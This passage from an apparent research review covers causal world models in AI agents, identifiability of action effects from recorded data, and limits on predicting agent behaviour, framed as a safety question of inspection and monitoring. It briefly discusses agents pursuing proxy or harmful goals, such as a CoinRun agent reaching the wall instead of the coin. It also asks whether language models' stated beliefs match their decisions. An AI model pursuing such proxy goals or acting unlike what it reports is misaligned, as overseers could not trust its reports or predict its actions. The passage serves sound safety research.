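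The gap is smaller for tasks that unfold over time, where the tester needs to know only the effects that an action has within the same time step. The algorithm recovers effects that appear in the next step, such as a block's new position after a push. But the recovered model may hold only for the conditions in which the tester queried the agent. Ceriscioli and Mohan give the example of a farm's irrigation system, which makes no difference to soil that rain has already soaked. Two days of tests in the rainy season would suggest that irrigation never affects the soil.

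The workshop results also require perfectly optimal agents. Ceriscioli and Mohan were still working on agents with some regret, so they had no equivalent of Richens and Everitt's second theorem, which gives a guarantee for imperfect agents. Scaling is a further obstacle, since in the worst case the work the algorithm requires grows exponentially with the number of variables. Twenty variables with two values each already have about a million combinations.

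### New goals and new environments

An agent can also face new goals in an unchanged environment. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) asked what an agent needs to handle them. Their agent sees the full state of its environment and receives goals made up of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another. A goal can also offer alternatives, as in their example of a maintenance robot that has to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. If the robot chooses well, its choice shows which of the two it is more likely to achieve.

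The agent is competent to depth $n$ if, for every goal with up to $n$ sub-goals in sequence, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Here $\delta$ is a proportional shortfall instead of a difference in utility. Let $P_{ss'}(a)$ be the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$. The theorem states that the agent's policy determines an estimate $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ of each such probability, with an error of at most

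$$\sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose an agent achieves goals with up to 101 sub-goals at least half as often as the best possible agent. Its behaviour is then enough to estimate a transition probability of 0.5 to within 0.1. If the agent does equally well with up to 10,001 sub-goals, the error is at most 0.01. Competence at long-horizon goals therefore requires an accurate model, even if the agent often fails.

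The bound is much weaker for rare events. For a transition with a probability of one in 1,000, the first agent's error could be about 0.006, six times the probability. An agent that competent could still treat the event as impossible. This is a serious limitation for safety, because many of the worst accidents start with rare events.

An agent needs no such model if its goals concern only the immediate result of its next action. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect performance by such a short-sighted agent reveals nothing about the size of any transition probability. Roughly, the agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

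They also tested their method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from recordings of random behaviour and failed completely on some goals at every depth tested, which violates the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This suggests the result does not depend on near-perfect competence, at least in an environment this small.

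Coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. Suppose a boiler's pressure always matches its gauge reading. An agent that knows how each valve setting changes the pressure and the reading can reach any pressure the boiler allows. It doesn't need to know whether the pressure drives the gauge or a controller adjusts the pressure to match the gauge, because both arrangements can produce the same transition probabilities. But if someone forces the gauge to a low reading, the pressure stays the same in the first arrangement and changes in the second. An agent could therefore excel at every task in its usual plant and still have no basis for predicting what happens after the gauge fails.

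### Average performance and unannounced changes

The theorems so far mostly assume good performance under every change or on every goal, while real evaluations measure average performance. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves results for low average regret and for agents that choose partly at random. Nayebi calls these results selection theorems, because good performance on a set of tasks selects for particular knowledge.

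The proofs turn predictions into bets. For instance, an agent might have to bet in advance on whether an action will succeed at most $k$ times in 10 attempts or more than $k$ times. If the true success rate is 0.7, an optimal agent bets on "more than $k$" for every $k$ up to 6 and on "at most $k$" from 7 up. Nayebi's formula converts this switching point into an estimate of 0.65. With 100 attempts, the estimate would be 0.695.

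When the agent cannot see the full state, simple bets reveal less. Nayebi shows that two environments can have different probabilities but call for the same bet in every test, because a bet at even odds reveals only whether an event is more likely than not. Comparing the event with lotteries of known odds solves this problem. With 10 lotteries and no regret, the typical error in the estimated probability is at most 0.05. An average regret of 1% raises this limit to 0.15.

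Assuming low average regret is more realistic, but it supports a weaker conclusion. If one test in 1,000 involves a slippery table, an agent can fail every one of those tests and still have low average regret. Nayebi stresses that tasks can force an agent to make only the distinctions that the tasks test.

These tests also reveal only some kinds of causal knowledge. They can show how often braking prevents a crash, which is a question about interventions, but they generally can't show whether braking would have prevented a particular crash that has already happened. That is a counterfactual question, and answering it requires further assumptions about how chance events would have turned out under a different action.

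*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the agent is told about the change. The agent has to infer which environment it is in from its own history alone. For example, a normal Push-T table and a slippery one could look identical, with the block in the same position on both. If the best push on one table is a bad push on the other, an agent that does well on both must have a different memory on each table when the block is in that position.

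They also calculate how different the memories must be. Suppose the agent always reaches the position and loses 10 points if it makes the wrong push there, after discounting for the delay. If its total loss is at most 1 point on each table, the two distributions of memory states must differ by at least 0.8, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. A second theorem gives conditions under which someone could decode the local effects of actions from the agent's memory. The memory must hold enough information to predict how well the agent can expect to do on a range of additional goals that test those effects.

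No agent can therefore do well on both tables if nothing in its history could reveal which one it is on, however good its causal model. The agent would first need evidence, such as the result of a test push chosen with Ceriscioli and Mohan's planning framework.

None of these theorems requires engineers to build an explicit causal graph into a model, and experiments give only partial support for doing so. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compares models with and without a graph, trained on matched data. The graph had no direct benefit when the models could observe the whole environment, and the model without one was just as accurate out of distribution. When they could observe only part of it, the correct graph limited the spread of errors.

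### From the theorems to safety

These results suggest a plan for safety. If every robust agent contains an accurate causal model, inspectors could extract the model and use it to check what the agent's actions would do. Richens and colleagues describe their theorem as a guarantee that the model can be extracted from any sufficiently capable agent, and note that the model becomes more accurate as the agent becomes more capable. The plan requires robust agents, models that people can read and good goals, and the theorems establish none of these for present systems.

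The theorems apply only to robust agents, and many current agents are not robust. LeWM often fails in Push-T when only the background colour changes, so the theorems imply nothing about what it has learned. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is much better evidence of adaptability, but it does not show that the model would have low regret under every intervention on a power grid or a road.

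The premise that an agent has low regret under all mixtures of interventions is also hard to check. A tester would have to try the agent under a great many of them, and would then already know much of what the extracted model was supposed to reveal. The model would still be useful for working out the effects of other changes or the best policy for another goal, but it could not be the original evidence that the agent is robust.

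The theorems are easier to use in reverse, to show that an agent is not fully robust. If an agent's decisions imply a false causal link or miss a real one, it cannot be optimal under every intervention. For example, a tester might find that an agent makes the same predictions about ice whether or not someone has gritted the road. That result would rule out full robustness and suggest where to look for failures.

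Extracting the model is a separate problem. The extraction methods have worked on environments with two hidden variables or 20 states, but a household robot's surroundings have too many variables for anyone to list. The methods also use a competent agent's choices to recover how the environment actually works, which may differ from what the agent believes. Predicting the agent's mistakes requires knowing those beliefs. Richens and colleagues show that their method can recover them if the agent acts consistently on its own model, but that is a further assumption. They also point out that finding a model in an agent's policy does not show that the agent plans with it.

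The theorems take the agent's goal as given. Richens and Everitt's third theorem shows that a causal model supports good decisions for any utility that depends on its variables, including a harmful one. Suppose a CoinRun agent had a perfect causal model of its levels and the goal of reaching the right-hand wall. If the designers rebuilt a level to block its path, it would find another way to the wall.

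## What must the training data contain for untried actions to be predicted correctly?

A robust agent needs causal knowledge, but recordings of behaviour may not contain enough information to learn it. Suppose a driver always brakes at red lights, and a world model learns from recordings of these approaches. Let $v_t$ be the car's speed and $a_t$ the change in speed that the pedals cause in one time step, so the true rule is $v_{t+1} = v_t + a_t$. The driver always sheds a fifth of the speed, which means that $a_t = -0.2v_t$. Three rules fit every recording perfectly:

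| Rule for the next speed | Braking by 2 m/s from 10 m/s | Accelerating by 2 m/s from 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| $v_t + a_t$ | 8 | 12 |
| $0.8v_t$ | 8 | 8 |
| $0.6v_t - a_t$ | 8 | 4 |

The rule $0.8v_t$ ignores the pedals, and $0.6v_t - a_t$ reverses their effect. More recordings of the same driver would not rule out either rule. The effect of accelerating at a red light is therefore not identifiable from these data. Something is identifiable if all models that best fit unlimited data of the same kind agree about it, apart from harmless changes of coordinates.

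*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) gives three conditions for inferring an action's effect from recordings. Positivity requires every action to have some chance of occurring in every state, and the driver violates this condition. Exchangeability requires that nothing outside the recorded state influences both the choice of action and its result. Consistency requires an action to have the same result whether the driver chose it or someone else imposed it.

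Habits in the training data can mislead a model even when they have exceptions. In an example from *IADD-TR* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), a self-driving car mostly accelerates near the start of its route and brakes near the destination. Braking is therefore correlated with being far along the route, and a model trained on little data may learn that braking moves the car forward.

### Two margins

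Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, worked out what the data must contain in a deliberately simple world. Its state $z_t$ is a list of numbers that changes according to

$$z_{t+1} = Az_t + Ba_t + \xi_t$$

where the matrices $A$ and $B$ give the effects of the state and the action, and $\xi_t$ is random noise. Everything is Gaussian, and each state coordinate has a variance of 1. The model receives only an observation $x_t = g(z_t)$. The function $g$ is unknown and can be highly nonlinear, but it never gives two states the same observation. The training objective resembles LeWM's.

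The representation margin concerns the state:

$$\gamma_{\text{rep}} = \lambda_{\min}(R) - \lambda_{\max}(R)^2, \qquad R = \mathrm{Cov}(Az_t + Ba_t)$$

Here $\lambda_{\min}(R)$ and $\lambda_{\max}(R)$ are the shares of the next state's variance that are predictable in its least and most predictable directions. If 60% of the variance is predictable in one direction, a nonlinear feature of that direction, such as its square, can be up to $0.6^2$, or 36%, predictable. If another direction is only 30% predictable, the proof no longer rules out an encoder that represents such a feature instead of the less predictable direction.

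The transition margin concerns the actions:

$$\rho_{\text{tr}} = \lambda_{\min}\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Cov}(a_t \mid z_t)]\big)$$

This is the variance that remains in the actions once the state is known, measured in the direction where they vary least. It is zero for the driver at the red light. It is also zero for a driver who varies the speed freely but always steers the same way in a given state, because steering is then the direction with the least variance.

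The main theorem is that if both margins are positive, every model with the lowest possible training error recovers the true state up to a rotation or reflection and correctly predicts the average result of every action in every state. A rotation or reflection does not affect a planner like LeWM's, which uses only distances between states. The theorem does not cover actions that nobody has tried, because Gaussian actions have some chance of taking any value, so in unlimited data every kind of action would occur in every kind of state, however rarely.

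### How a small error can hide a large one

Real training stops short of the lowest possible error, and then the size of the transition margin matters. Let $\delta$ be a model's average squared error on recorded behaviour, beyond what the noise makes unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any $\delta$ there is a model whose error on a wider range of actions is

$$\frac{\delta}{\rho_{\text{tr}}}$$

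These wider actions centre on the usual action for each state but have a variance of 1 in every direction.

Suppose the recorded actions follow a fixed habit plus exploration noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The margin is the variance of the noise, $0.1^2 = 0.01$. Now suppose a model is correct except that it predicts one extra unit of movement for each unit by which an action departs from the habit. In the recordings these departures have a variance of 0.01, so the mistake adds only 0.01 to the squared error. For the wider actions it adds 1, which is 100 times as much and as large as the entire variance of one state coordinate. This ratio would be 4 with a noise standard deviation of 0.5, and 10,000 with one of 0.01.

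The theorem shows that such a model exists, but not that training will produce it. Other models could be worse, so the factor of 100 is not an upper limit. Collecting more data helps, but slowly. In ordinary linear regression, an engineer would need about 100 times as many recordings with noise of 0.1 as with noise of 1 to estimate an action's effect equally well.

Experiments tested the theory with two-dimensional states and actions, four nonlinear versions of $g$ and 100,000 recorded steps per run. The overall spread of the actions stayed constant, and only the strength of their dependence on the state changed. Without exploration noise, the models predicted the effects of the usual actions accurately and those of other actions badly. They also could not separate the effect of the state from that of the action. Both problems shrank as the noise increased.

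A histogram of the actions would have looked the same at every noise level, so an engineer cannot judge coverage by how much the actions vary overall. A better check is to predict the actions from the state and measure the variance the prediction doesn't explain.

These errors also made plans worse. A planner chose among 210 fixed six-step action sequences, at least one of which could reach each goal exactly. Because the sequences were fixed, it could not search for actions whose results the model predicted too favourably, as the cross-entropy method can. It still missed its goals when the recorded actions had varied little, but its average miss was almost zero when they had varied a lot.

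In a separate experiment on the representation margin, errors changed smoothly as the margin crossed zero, so data that narrowly fail this condition can still be useful.

### Random walks and purposeful movement

The result for the state builds on *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026). LeJEPA, the training method that LeWM extends to actions, trains an encoder without a predictor. The encoder learns to give similar latent states to related images, such as two frames of a video, while keeping the latent states Gaussian.

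Klindt and colleagues consider a world in which each coordinate of the state is Gaussian and has a correlation of $\rho$ with its value in the related image. Let $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ be the shares of a latent coordinate's variance that are linear, quadratic and cubic in the true state, and so on. The correlation between its two values is

$$w_1\rho + w_2\rho^2 + w_3\rho^3 + \dots \le \rho$$

If $\rho$ is 0.9, a purely linear coordinate has a correlation of 0.9 and a purely quadratic one only 0.81. Any nonlinear distortion makes the latent states less similar, so the best encoder recovers the true state up to a rotation or reflection. A converse theorem shows that, among worlds with independent coordinates, additive noise and an unchanging distribution, only Gaussian ones guarantee this linear recovery. A further theorem shows that planning in the recovered space gives the same plans as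 in the true one, as long as rotating the space does not change the costs.

They then tested the effect of data that do not fit the theory, using Reacher, a simulated arm whose state consists of two joint angles. One encoder learned from images of angles that followed a Gaussian random walk, and another from 10,000 episodes in which a trained agent moved the arm towards goals. With the random walk, a linear fit between the latent state and the angles had an R² of up to 0.95 in either direction. With goal-directed movement, the R² of the fit from the angles to the latent state never exceeded 0.50.

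The encoder trained on goal-directed data still retained some information about the two angles. With frames eight steps apart, a linear readout recovered them with R² values of 0.80 and 0.78. With consecutive frames, it recovered the first angle moderately well (0.71) but not the second (−0.03). In tests on 30 pairs of starts and goals, straight lines through the random-walk encoder's latent space gave paths about as short as the ideal ones, while the goal-directed encoder's paths were longer.

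Klindt and colleagues recommend exploration that resembles a random walk in all directions. The experiment supports this, but it does not show that purposeful movement itself caused the worse results with goal-directed data, because that data also violated other assumptions. For instance, one joint moved faster than the other. The team also generated the random walk synthetically, sampling joint angles and rendering the images without an arm having to carry out the movements.

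The conditions are also not necessary for a useful latent state. For example, LeWM's latent state contains the block's location, although the expert recordings it learned from are unlikely to be Gaussian.

### Separating the cup from the knife

Rotating the latent states does not change the distances between them, but it affects any component that uses one latent variable at a time. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that has to slide a cup to the left without disturbing a nearby knife. If one latent variable mixes the two positions, a correction meant for the cup can also move the knife. No statistic of the latent states can reveal the mixing, because a standard Gaussian distribution is the same after any rotation.

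DSReg instead examines which parts of the observation each latent number affects. Suppose the cup's position affects pixels 1 and 2, and the knife's affects pixels 3 and 4. If each latent number represents one position, there are four links between latent numbers and pixels. If each mixes both positions, it affects all four pixels, and there are eight links. DSReg searches for the rotation with the fewest links, using an approximation of the count that a computer can optimise. Zheng and colleagues prove that minimising the exact count recovers each variable, up to sign and order, if no two variables affect exactly the same set of pixels and their effects do not cancel out. The brightness of a lamp and the sensitivity of a camera would violate the first condition if each affected every pixel.

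The method works on an already trained encoder and loses no information because it only rotates the latent states. In simulations, it improved results on all six tests in which a component could use only a few latent numbers, including control learned from few examples, short-term prediction and the detection of surprising changes. With encoders trained on images, it did as well as a rotation fitted using the true variables.

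DSReg's main appeal for safety is that a monitor could watch the knife's position directly. But DSReg requires an encoder that already recovers the state up to a linear transformation, so it cannot repair an encoder that failed to recover part of the state because of its training data. Nobody has yet tested DSReg on a physical robot.

### How far the proofs reach

All these results assume that an observation contains the full state, but a Push-T image doesn't show speed or friction. Missing information can also distort the apparent effects of actions. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that when a hidden factor influences both an action and its result, different systems can produce identical recordings but respond differently to an intervention. For example, if a driver brakes gently whenever the road feels icy and the camera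 can't show the ice, gentle braking will seem to cause long stopping distances.

The dynamics in Zhang and colleagues' main theorem are also far simpler than those of most robot tasks. Doubling a push in their setting doubles its effect, whereas a push in Push-T does nothing to the block until the agent touches it. *I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026) extends the theory to nonlinear dynamics and recovers individual variables, but it requires at least $2d+1$ actions that change the dynamics in sufficiently different ways, where $d$ is the number of state variables. A state with five variables, such as the agent's two coordinates and the block's two coordinates and angle, would need 11 actions. The theorem still assumes fully informative observations, and it guarantees that the model's predictions match the true dynamics only where there are data.

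The main theorem also covers only the average result of an action. If a push sends a block left half the time and right half the time, a model that predicts the average will predict that the block stays in the middle. *WhatIf* (2026) proves that even correct probabilities for every action are not enough to answer counterfactual questions about particular cases.

The positive theorems therefore do not guarantee correct predictions for any current robot, but the negative result applies much more widely. If the state completely determines the recorded action, a flexible model can predict anything for other actions without increasing its training error. This is as true in a kitchen as in a linear world, and only different data or justified assumptions about the dynamics can constrain those predictions.

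### Familiar actions in unfamiliar combinations

In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) looked for the same weakness in working world models. They trained models on four standard tasks, including Push-T, and tested them on eight variants with new goals. In Avoid-T, for example, the agent has to move around without touching the block. Every position and every action was within the range of the training data, but some combinations of the two were rare. Push-T experts who are far from the block usually move towards it, so the recordings rarely show them moving away.

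Models trained on Push-T did poorly on Avoid-T. The team also replaced the recorded actions with others and measured how much the predictions changed. They changed less in regions where the experts' behaviour was more predictable, as they would if the model had partly learned the experts' habits instead of the effects of actions.

Habit explains only part of the failure. Models that received the true positions instead of images planned at least as well on Avoid-T as on Push-T, so the encoder probably caused much of the failure on Avoid-T. In tasks that required precise contact with objects, even these models did worse because their learned dynamics were wrong, and their prediction errors often grew by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

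Nam and colleagues argue that covering every combination of state and action is neither realistic nor necessary. Each part of the next state may depend on only a few variables, in which case the data need to cover only combinations of those variables. For example, the driver who always brakes at red lights presumably accelerates at green ones. If an engineer builds in the assumption that the pedals work the same way at both, the green-light recordings show how fast the car would go if it accelerated at a red light, but they contain no information about hitting crossing traffic.

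### Collecting varied actions safely

The simplest way to get varied data is to add randomness to an expert's actions. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* replaced a share of the experts' actions with random ones. As that share grew, the models' errors under unfamiliar policies fell, by up to a factor of about 100 for adversarial policies. Among 1,240 trained models, those with more accurate causal graphs predicted better in new conditions only because more randomness had improved both. Randomness also helps with hidden factors such as ice, because random actions, like randomised treatments in a medical trial, don't depend on those factors.

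Engineers can also collect data specifically to fill gaps in the training set. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks and found that its errors were concentrated where data were sparse. They then selected new trajectories for which the model's predictions were least stable. As few as 50 of these were enough to adapt the model to an environment it had not been trained on. In a simulator, engineers can also return to a recorded state and try a different action. *pico-WAM* (2026) reports that adding such branches to the training data improved a model's ranking of possible plans.

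The best evidence from real hardware comes from Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *PlayWorld*. They let a robot arm play with objects while a language model that could see the scene suggested varied things to do. They then trained video world models on different datasets of equal size and scored them on the visual difference between predicted and real video, so lower scores are better.

| Training data | Successful grasps | Missed grasps | Sliding objects | Collisions |
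|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations, 6 hours | 0.084 | 0.080 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| Human play, 6 hours | 0.086 | 0.071 | 0.089 | 0.080 |
| Robot play, 6 hours | 0.082 | 0.066 | 0.077 | 0.074 |
| Robot play, 30 hours | 0.071 | 0.064 | 0.073 | 0.076 |

With six hours of data, robot play reduced the prediction error for missed grasps by about 18%. It barely improved the prediction of successful grasps, which the demonstrations already covered. The system could run unattended for up to eight hours, so collecting the extra data took fairly little human labour. It could run safely because joint limits prevented drastic movements and the robot retrieved objects that drifted out of reach. The joint limits also kept the most violent events out of the recordings.

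A laboratory robot can drop a cup without serious consequences, but a driving mistake can be dangerous. Qu and colleagues point out that the experience missing from recordings of competent driving is mostly failure, which nobody can collect on public roads. Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) report in *ReSim* that models trained only on safe driving therefore tend to predict a safe future even when the planned action would take the car off the road.

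ReSim added 88,000 clips from a driving simulator, some with random steering and speeds, to about 4 million real ones. On 540 real scenes, the average gap between the requested path and the path in the predicted video fell from 1.18 to 0.86 for ordinary expert driving. For dangerous actions, people preferred ReSim's videos to other models' videos, both for realism and for following the requested path. This evidence is weaker because the judges had no recording of what would really have happened.

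Small, safe variations are only a partial substitute for trying more extreme actions. In Zhang and colleagues' linear world, enough recordings of slightly varied braking would reveal the effect of braking hard. Real tyres grip up to a limit and then slip, so recordings of gentle braking on a dry road give little indication of when a car will skid. Finding out requires making a car skid on a test track or using a simulator that already models tyres correctly.

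## How well can outsiders predict an agent's behaviour in an untested situation?

Several internal models of the world may fit everything an agent has done so far, yet lead it to different decisions in a new situation. Similarly, recordings of a driver who always brakes at red lights fit several rules about what the pedals do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much an outside observer can predict from an agent's behaviour.

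The observer might be a regulator or a customer, who sees the agent's inputs, its decisions and their results, but not the model behind the decisions. Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent acts as if it had a causal model of its environment and chose the decision with the highest expected utility in that model. A "belief" here means any probability that follows from that model, however the system works inside.

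### Grounding and predictability

An agent is grounded in an environment if its beliefs about the results of its decisions match what really happens there. Let $P_d(V)$ be the true distribution of all the relevant variables $V$ after decision $d$, and $\hat{P}_d(V)$ the distribution in the agent's internal model. Grounding means that

$$\hat{P}_d(V) = P_d(V) \quad \text{for every decision } d$$

Assuming that an agent is grounded is generous, since a grounded agent is an expert on its training environment. An observer with enough data can then predict what the agent will choose in that environment. Prediction becomes difficult when something in the environment changes, because two grounded agents can disagree about what the change will do.

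To compare two decisions in the new situation, Bellot and colleagues use the preference gap, which is the difference between the utilities the agent expects from them:

$$\Delta_{d > d^*} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}[Y \mid d] - \hat{\mathbb{E}}[Y \mid d^*]$$

Utility $Y$ lies between 0 and 1, so the gap lies between −1 and 1. The observer doesn't know the gap but can calculate its smallest value across the internal models that fit the data. If that value is above zero, $d$ is better than $d^*$ under every one of those models, so the agent will not choose $d^*$.

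An agent is weakly predictable in a situation if an observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. Weak predictability may be enough for safety, as long as the observer can rule out the dangerous decisions.

### A medical agent and a second drug

In the paper's main example, an agent chooses between two treatments, A and B, for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. Patients come in five equally common types, which the observer cannot see. The agent is grounded in this population. It then has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone healthy blood pressure. The table shows two internal models the agent might have. In each pair, the result for treatment A comes first.

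| Patient type | Healthy blood pressure without the drug | Results without the drug | With the drug, model 1 | With the drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | fails, works | fails, works | fails, works |
| 2 | No | fails, works | fails, fails | works, fails |
| 3 | No | works, fails | fails, works | works, fails |
| 4 | Yes | works, works | works, works | works, works |
| 5 | No | fails, fails | fails, works | works, fails |
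| Success rate | | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Without the drug, the two models are identical, so no amount of data from the original population can tell them apart. With the drug, an agent with model 1 expects success rates of 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, and chooses B. An agent with model 2 expects 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B, and chooses A.

The observer can still work out limits. Types 1 and 4 already have healthy blood pressure, so the drug changes nothing for them. They make up 40% of patients, and among them B always works and A works half the time. The other 60% have never had healthy blood pressure, and the agent might believe anything about how they would respond. Treatment A's expected success rate with the drug could therefore be as low as 0.2 or as high as 0.8, and B's could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1. The smallest possible gaps are

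$$\min \Delta_{B > A} = 0.4 - 0.8 = -0.4 \qquad \min \Delta_{A > B} = 0.2 - 1 = -0.8$$

Both gaps are negative, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment. Model 2 produces the first gap exactly. Producing the second would require another model, in which the drug makes B work for everyone and A work only for type 4.

The gap in B's favour could be anything from −0.4 to 0.8, so an observer who had to bet would probably choose B. But the theory gives only the range that the competing models cover and doesn't assign them probabilities, which Bellot and colleagues acknowledge as a possible limitation. A safety case that relied on the agent choosing B would need a further reason to exclude model 2.

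### How common the new condition has to be

The first theorem turns this reasoning into a general test. Its simplest case is a prediction for a whole population, where the decision doesn't affect how common the new condition is. Let $p$ be the share of training cases that already meet the condition, and let $s_d$ and $s_{d^*}$ be the average utilities of the two decisions in those cases. The smallest gap is then

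$$\min \Delta_{d > d^*} = p\,(s_d - s_{d^*}) - (1 - p)$$

The first term comes from cases the observer has seen, and the second is the worst case for all the others. For the two treatments, the result is $0.4 \times (1 - 0.5) - 0.6 = -0.4$, as before. If 70% of patients had healthy blood pressure initially, and the treatments had the same results among them as before, the smallest possible gap would be 0.05, so the observer could be sure that the agent would choose B.

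Without further assumptions, no other analysis of the same data could rule out more decisions than this test does. Whenever the test fails to rule out a decision, Bellot and colleagues can construct two internal models that fit all the data and favour different decisions.

Even if one decision always succeeded under the new condition and the other always failed, the observer could rule out the failing one only if the condition held in more than half of the training cases, and few people would call such a condition novel. For a condition that hardly ever occurred in training, the smallest gap is close to −1, and the observer can learn almost nothing from past behaviour about what the agent will do.

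Observing the agent in several environments makes it easier to predict. Suppose the new situation fixes both blood pressure and diet, and each required value already occurs in 80% of patients, independently of the other, so 64% have both. With the same success rates as before, the smallest gap in favour of B is −0.04, just too low for a prediction. Suppose the observer has also watched the agent in a hospital that gives every patient the required diet, and the agent is grounded there too. In that hospital 80% of patients meet both conditions, and if the success rates among them are the same, the smallest gap rises to 0.2. Bellot and colleagues prove that adding environments of this kind never widens the range. An observer can also take the best evidence about each decision from a different environment.

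### When nobody says what will change

In these examples, both the agent and the observer know what the change is. Bellot and colleagues also consider an agent that knows something will alter patients' blood pressure, but not how. They prove that, in this case, no amount of data lets the observer narrow down the agent's behaviour. The gap between any two decisions can be anything from −1 to 1.

Nobody has seen the same patient at both levels of blood pressure, so any record of past results is compatible with two opposite beliefs. The agent might believe that every patient has one level at which B works and A fails, and that the change will move all patients to that level, or it might equally believe the reverse.

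A little information about the change restores some predictability. If the observer and the agent both know that the share of patients with healthy blood pressure will rise from 40% to 90% after the change, the gap in favour of B cannot be lower than about −0.55. The data still put no limit on the gap in favour of A.

The theorem applies to an agent that knows something has changed. An agent that doesn't notice is much easier to predict, because it will go on acting on its old beliefs. If the table becomes sticky without a Push-T planner detecting it, the planner will plan as usual, at least until the block fails to move as expected. The ability to detect change may therefore improve an agent's decisions but make them harder for outsiders to predict.

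### Imperfect agents

Real agents have inaccurate beliefs and sometimes choose badly. Bellot and colleagues relax their assumptions one at a time and recalculate the limits for the two treatments. The table gives the lowest possible value of each gap.

| What the observer assumes | B over A | A over B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact beliefs, and a drug that fixes blood pressure | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The same, but beliefs may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
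| The same drug, but the agent pursues a proxy goal | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Exact beliefs, but only the new share with healthy blood pressure is known | −0.55 | −1 |
| Exact beliefs, and a wholly unspecified change | −1 | −1 |

In the second row, the agent's probability for any event can be wrong by up to 10 percentage points (a total variation distance of 0.1). Bellot and colleagues estimated these two limits by sampling random distributions, which can miss the worst case. Applying the full error of 0.1 to each treatment's results gives slightly lower limits of −0.6 and −0.9.

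An agent may also have learned a proxy for the intended goal, like the CoinRun agent that moved to the right instead of seeking the coin. The third row assumes that when a patient recovers by the intended measure, the agent's measure agrees at least 90% of the time. The possible 10% disagreement causes little of the loss of predictability. Even with perfect agreement about recoveries, the limit for B over A would still be −0.6, because the observer has assumed nothing about how the agent scores patients who do not recover, and it might count some of them as successes. Predicting an agent therefore requires knowing how it values bad outcomes as well as good ones.

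Imperfect optimisation has a simpler effect. Suppose the agent reliably prefers one decision to another only if the expected difference is greater than a threshold $\lambda$. The observer then has to show that the smallest gap is above $\lambda$, not just above zero. In the population where 70% of patients had healthy blood pressure, the guaranteed gap was 0.05, so the observer could no longer rule out treatment A if the agent ignored differences below 0.1.

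Knowing the causal structure of an agent's model can make its behaviour easier to predict. Suppose the observer knows that, in the agent's model, no hidden factor influences both blood pressure and recovery. Success rates among patients who already have healthy blood pressure then apply to everyone who takes the drug. These rates are 0.5 for A and 1 for B, so the agent will choose B. Bellot and colleagues prove that weaker knowledge also narrows the range of possible behaviour, such as knowing that hidden influences disappear once patients are divided into two groups by some measured characteristic.

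The assumptions used to predict an agent's behaviour must hold in the agent's own model. A doctor may be certain that no hidden factor exists, but the prediction fails if the agent has learned otherwise. Bellot and colleagues suggest telling the agent about the situation's structure so that it can update its model. This assumes that the agent will understand and accept what it is told.

### What the observer needs to see

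The theorems assume positivity, which the red-light driver violates. In the original population, a fully trained agent would probably give everyone treatment B, so the observer would need records from when the agent was still exploring to see any results for A.

The theorems also assume unlimited data, a utility the observer can measure, and an environment without causal loops. The last assumption is a serious restriction for robots, whose actions and observations continually affect each other. Bellot and colleagues warn that their limits may be unreliable where feedback matters.

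An observer who can set the agent tasks is better placed to predict its behaviour than one who only watches. Richens and colleagues point out that planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and that inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from a policy and a world model. Their method derives the world model from the policy and the goal. It needs an agent that will pursue whatever goals the tester chooses, whereas Bellot and colleagues' observer can't set goals. Bellot and colleagues' limits on prediction don't contradict the theorem that a robust agent's decisions reveal its causal model, because that theorem relies on decisions under interventions that their observer has never seen.

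### Do AI systems act on consistent beliefs?

If an agent did not maximise anything, its past choices would be a poor guide even to familiar situations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of an agent departing from its goal. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, navigate mazes drawn as text. When a maze had a locked door, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. An observer who assumed that the agent acted only to reach the goal would have predicted most of its moves, but not that it would sometimes collect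 a useless key.

Bellot and colleagues do not use what an agent says about itself. An observer could ask a language model for its beliefs and predict its decisions from the answers. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such answers include all the information the model uses to decide. The researchers asked language models for the probability that a patient had a certain condition and then, in a separate conversation, for a diagnosis. If the stated probability included all that information, the diagnosis would add nothing beyond it about whether the patient had the condition.

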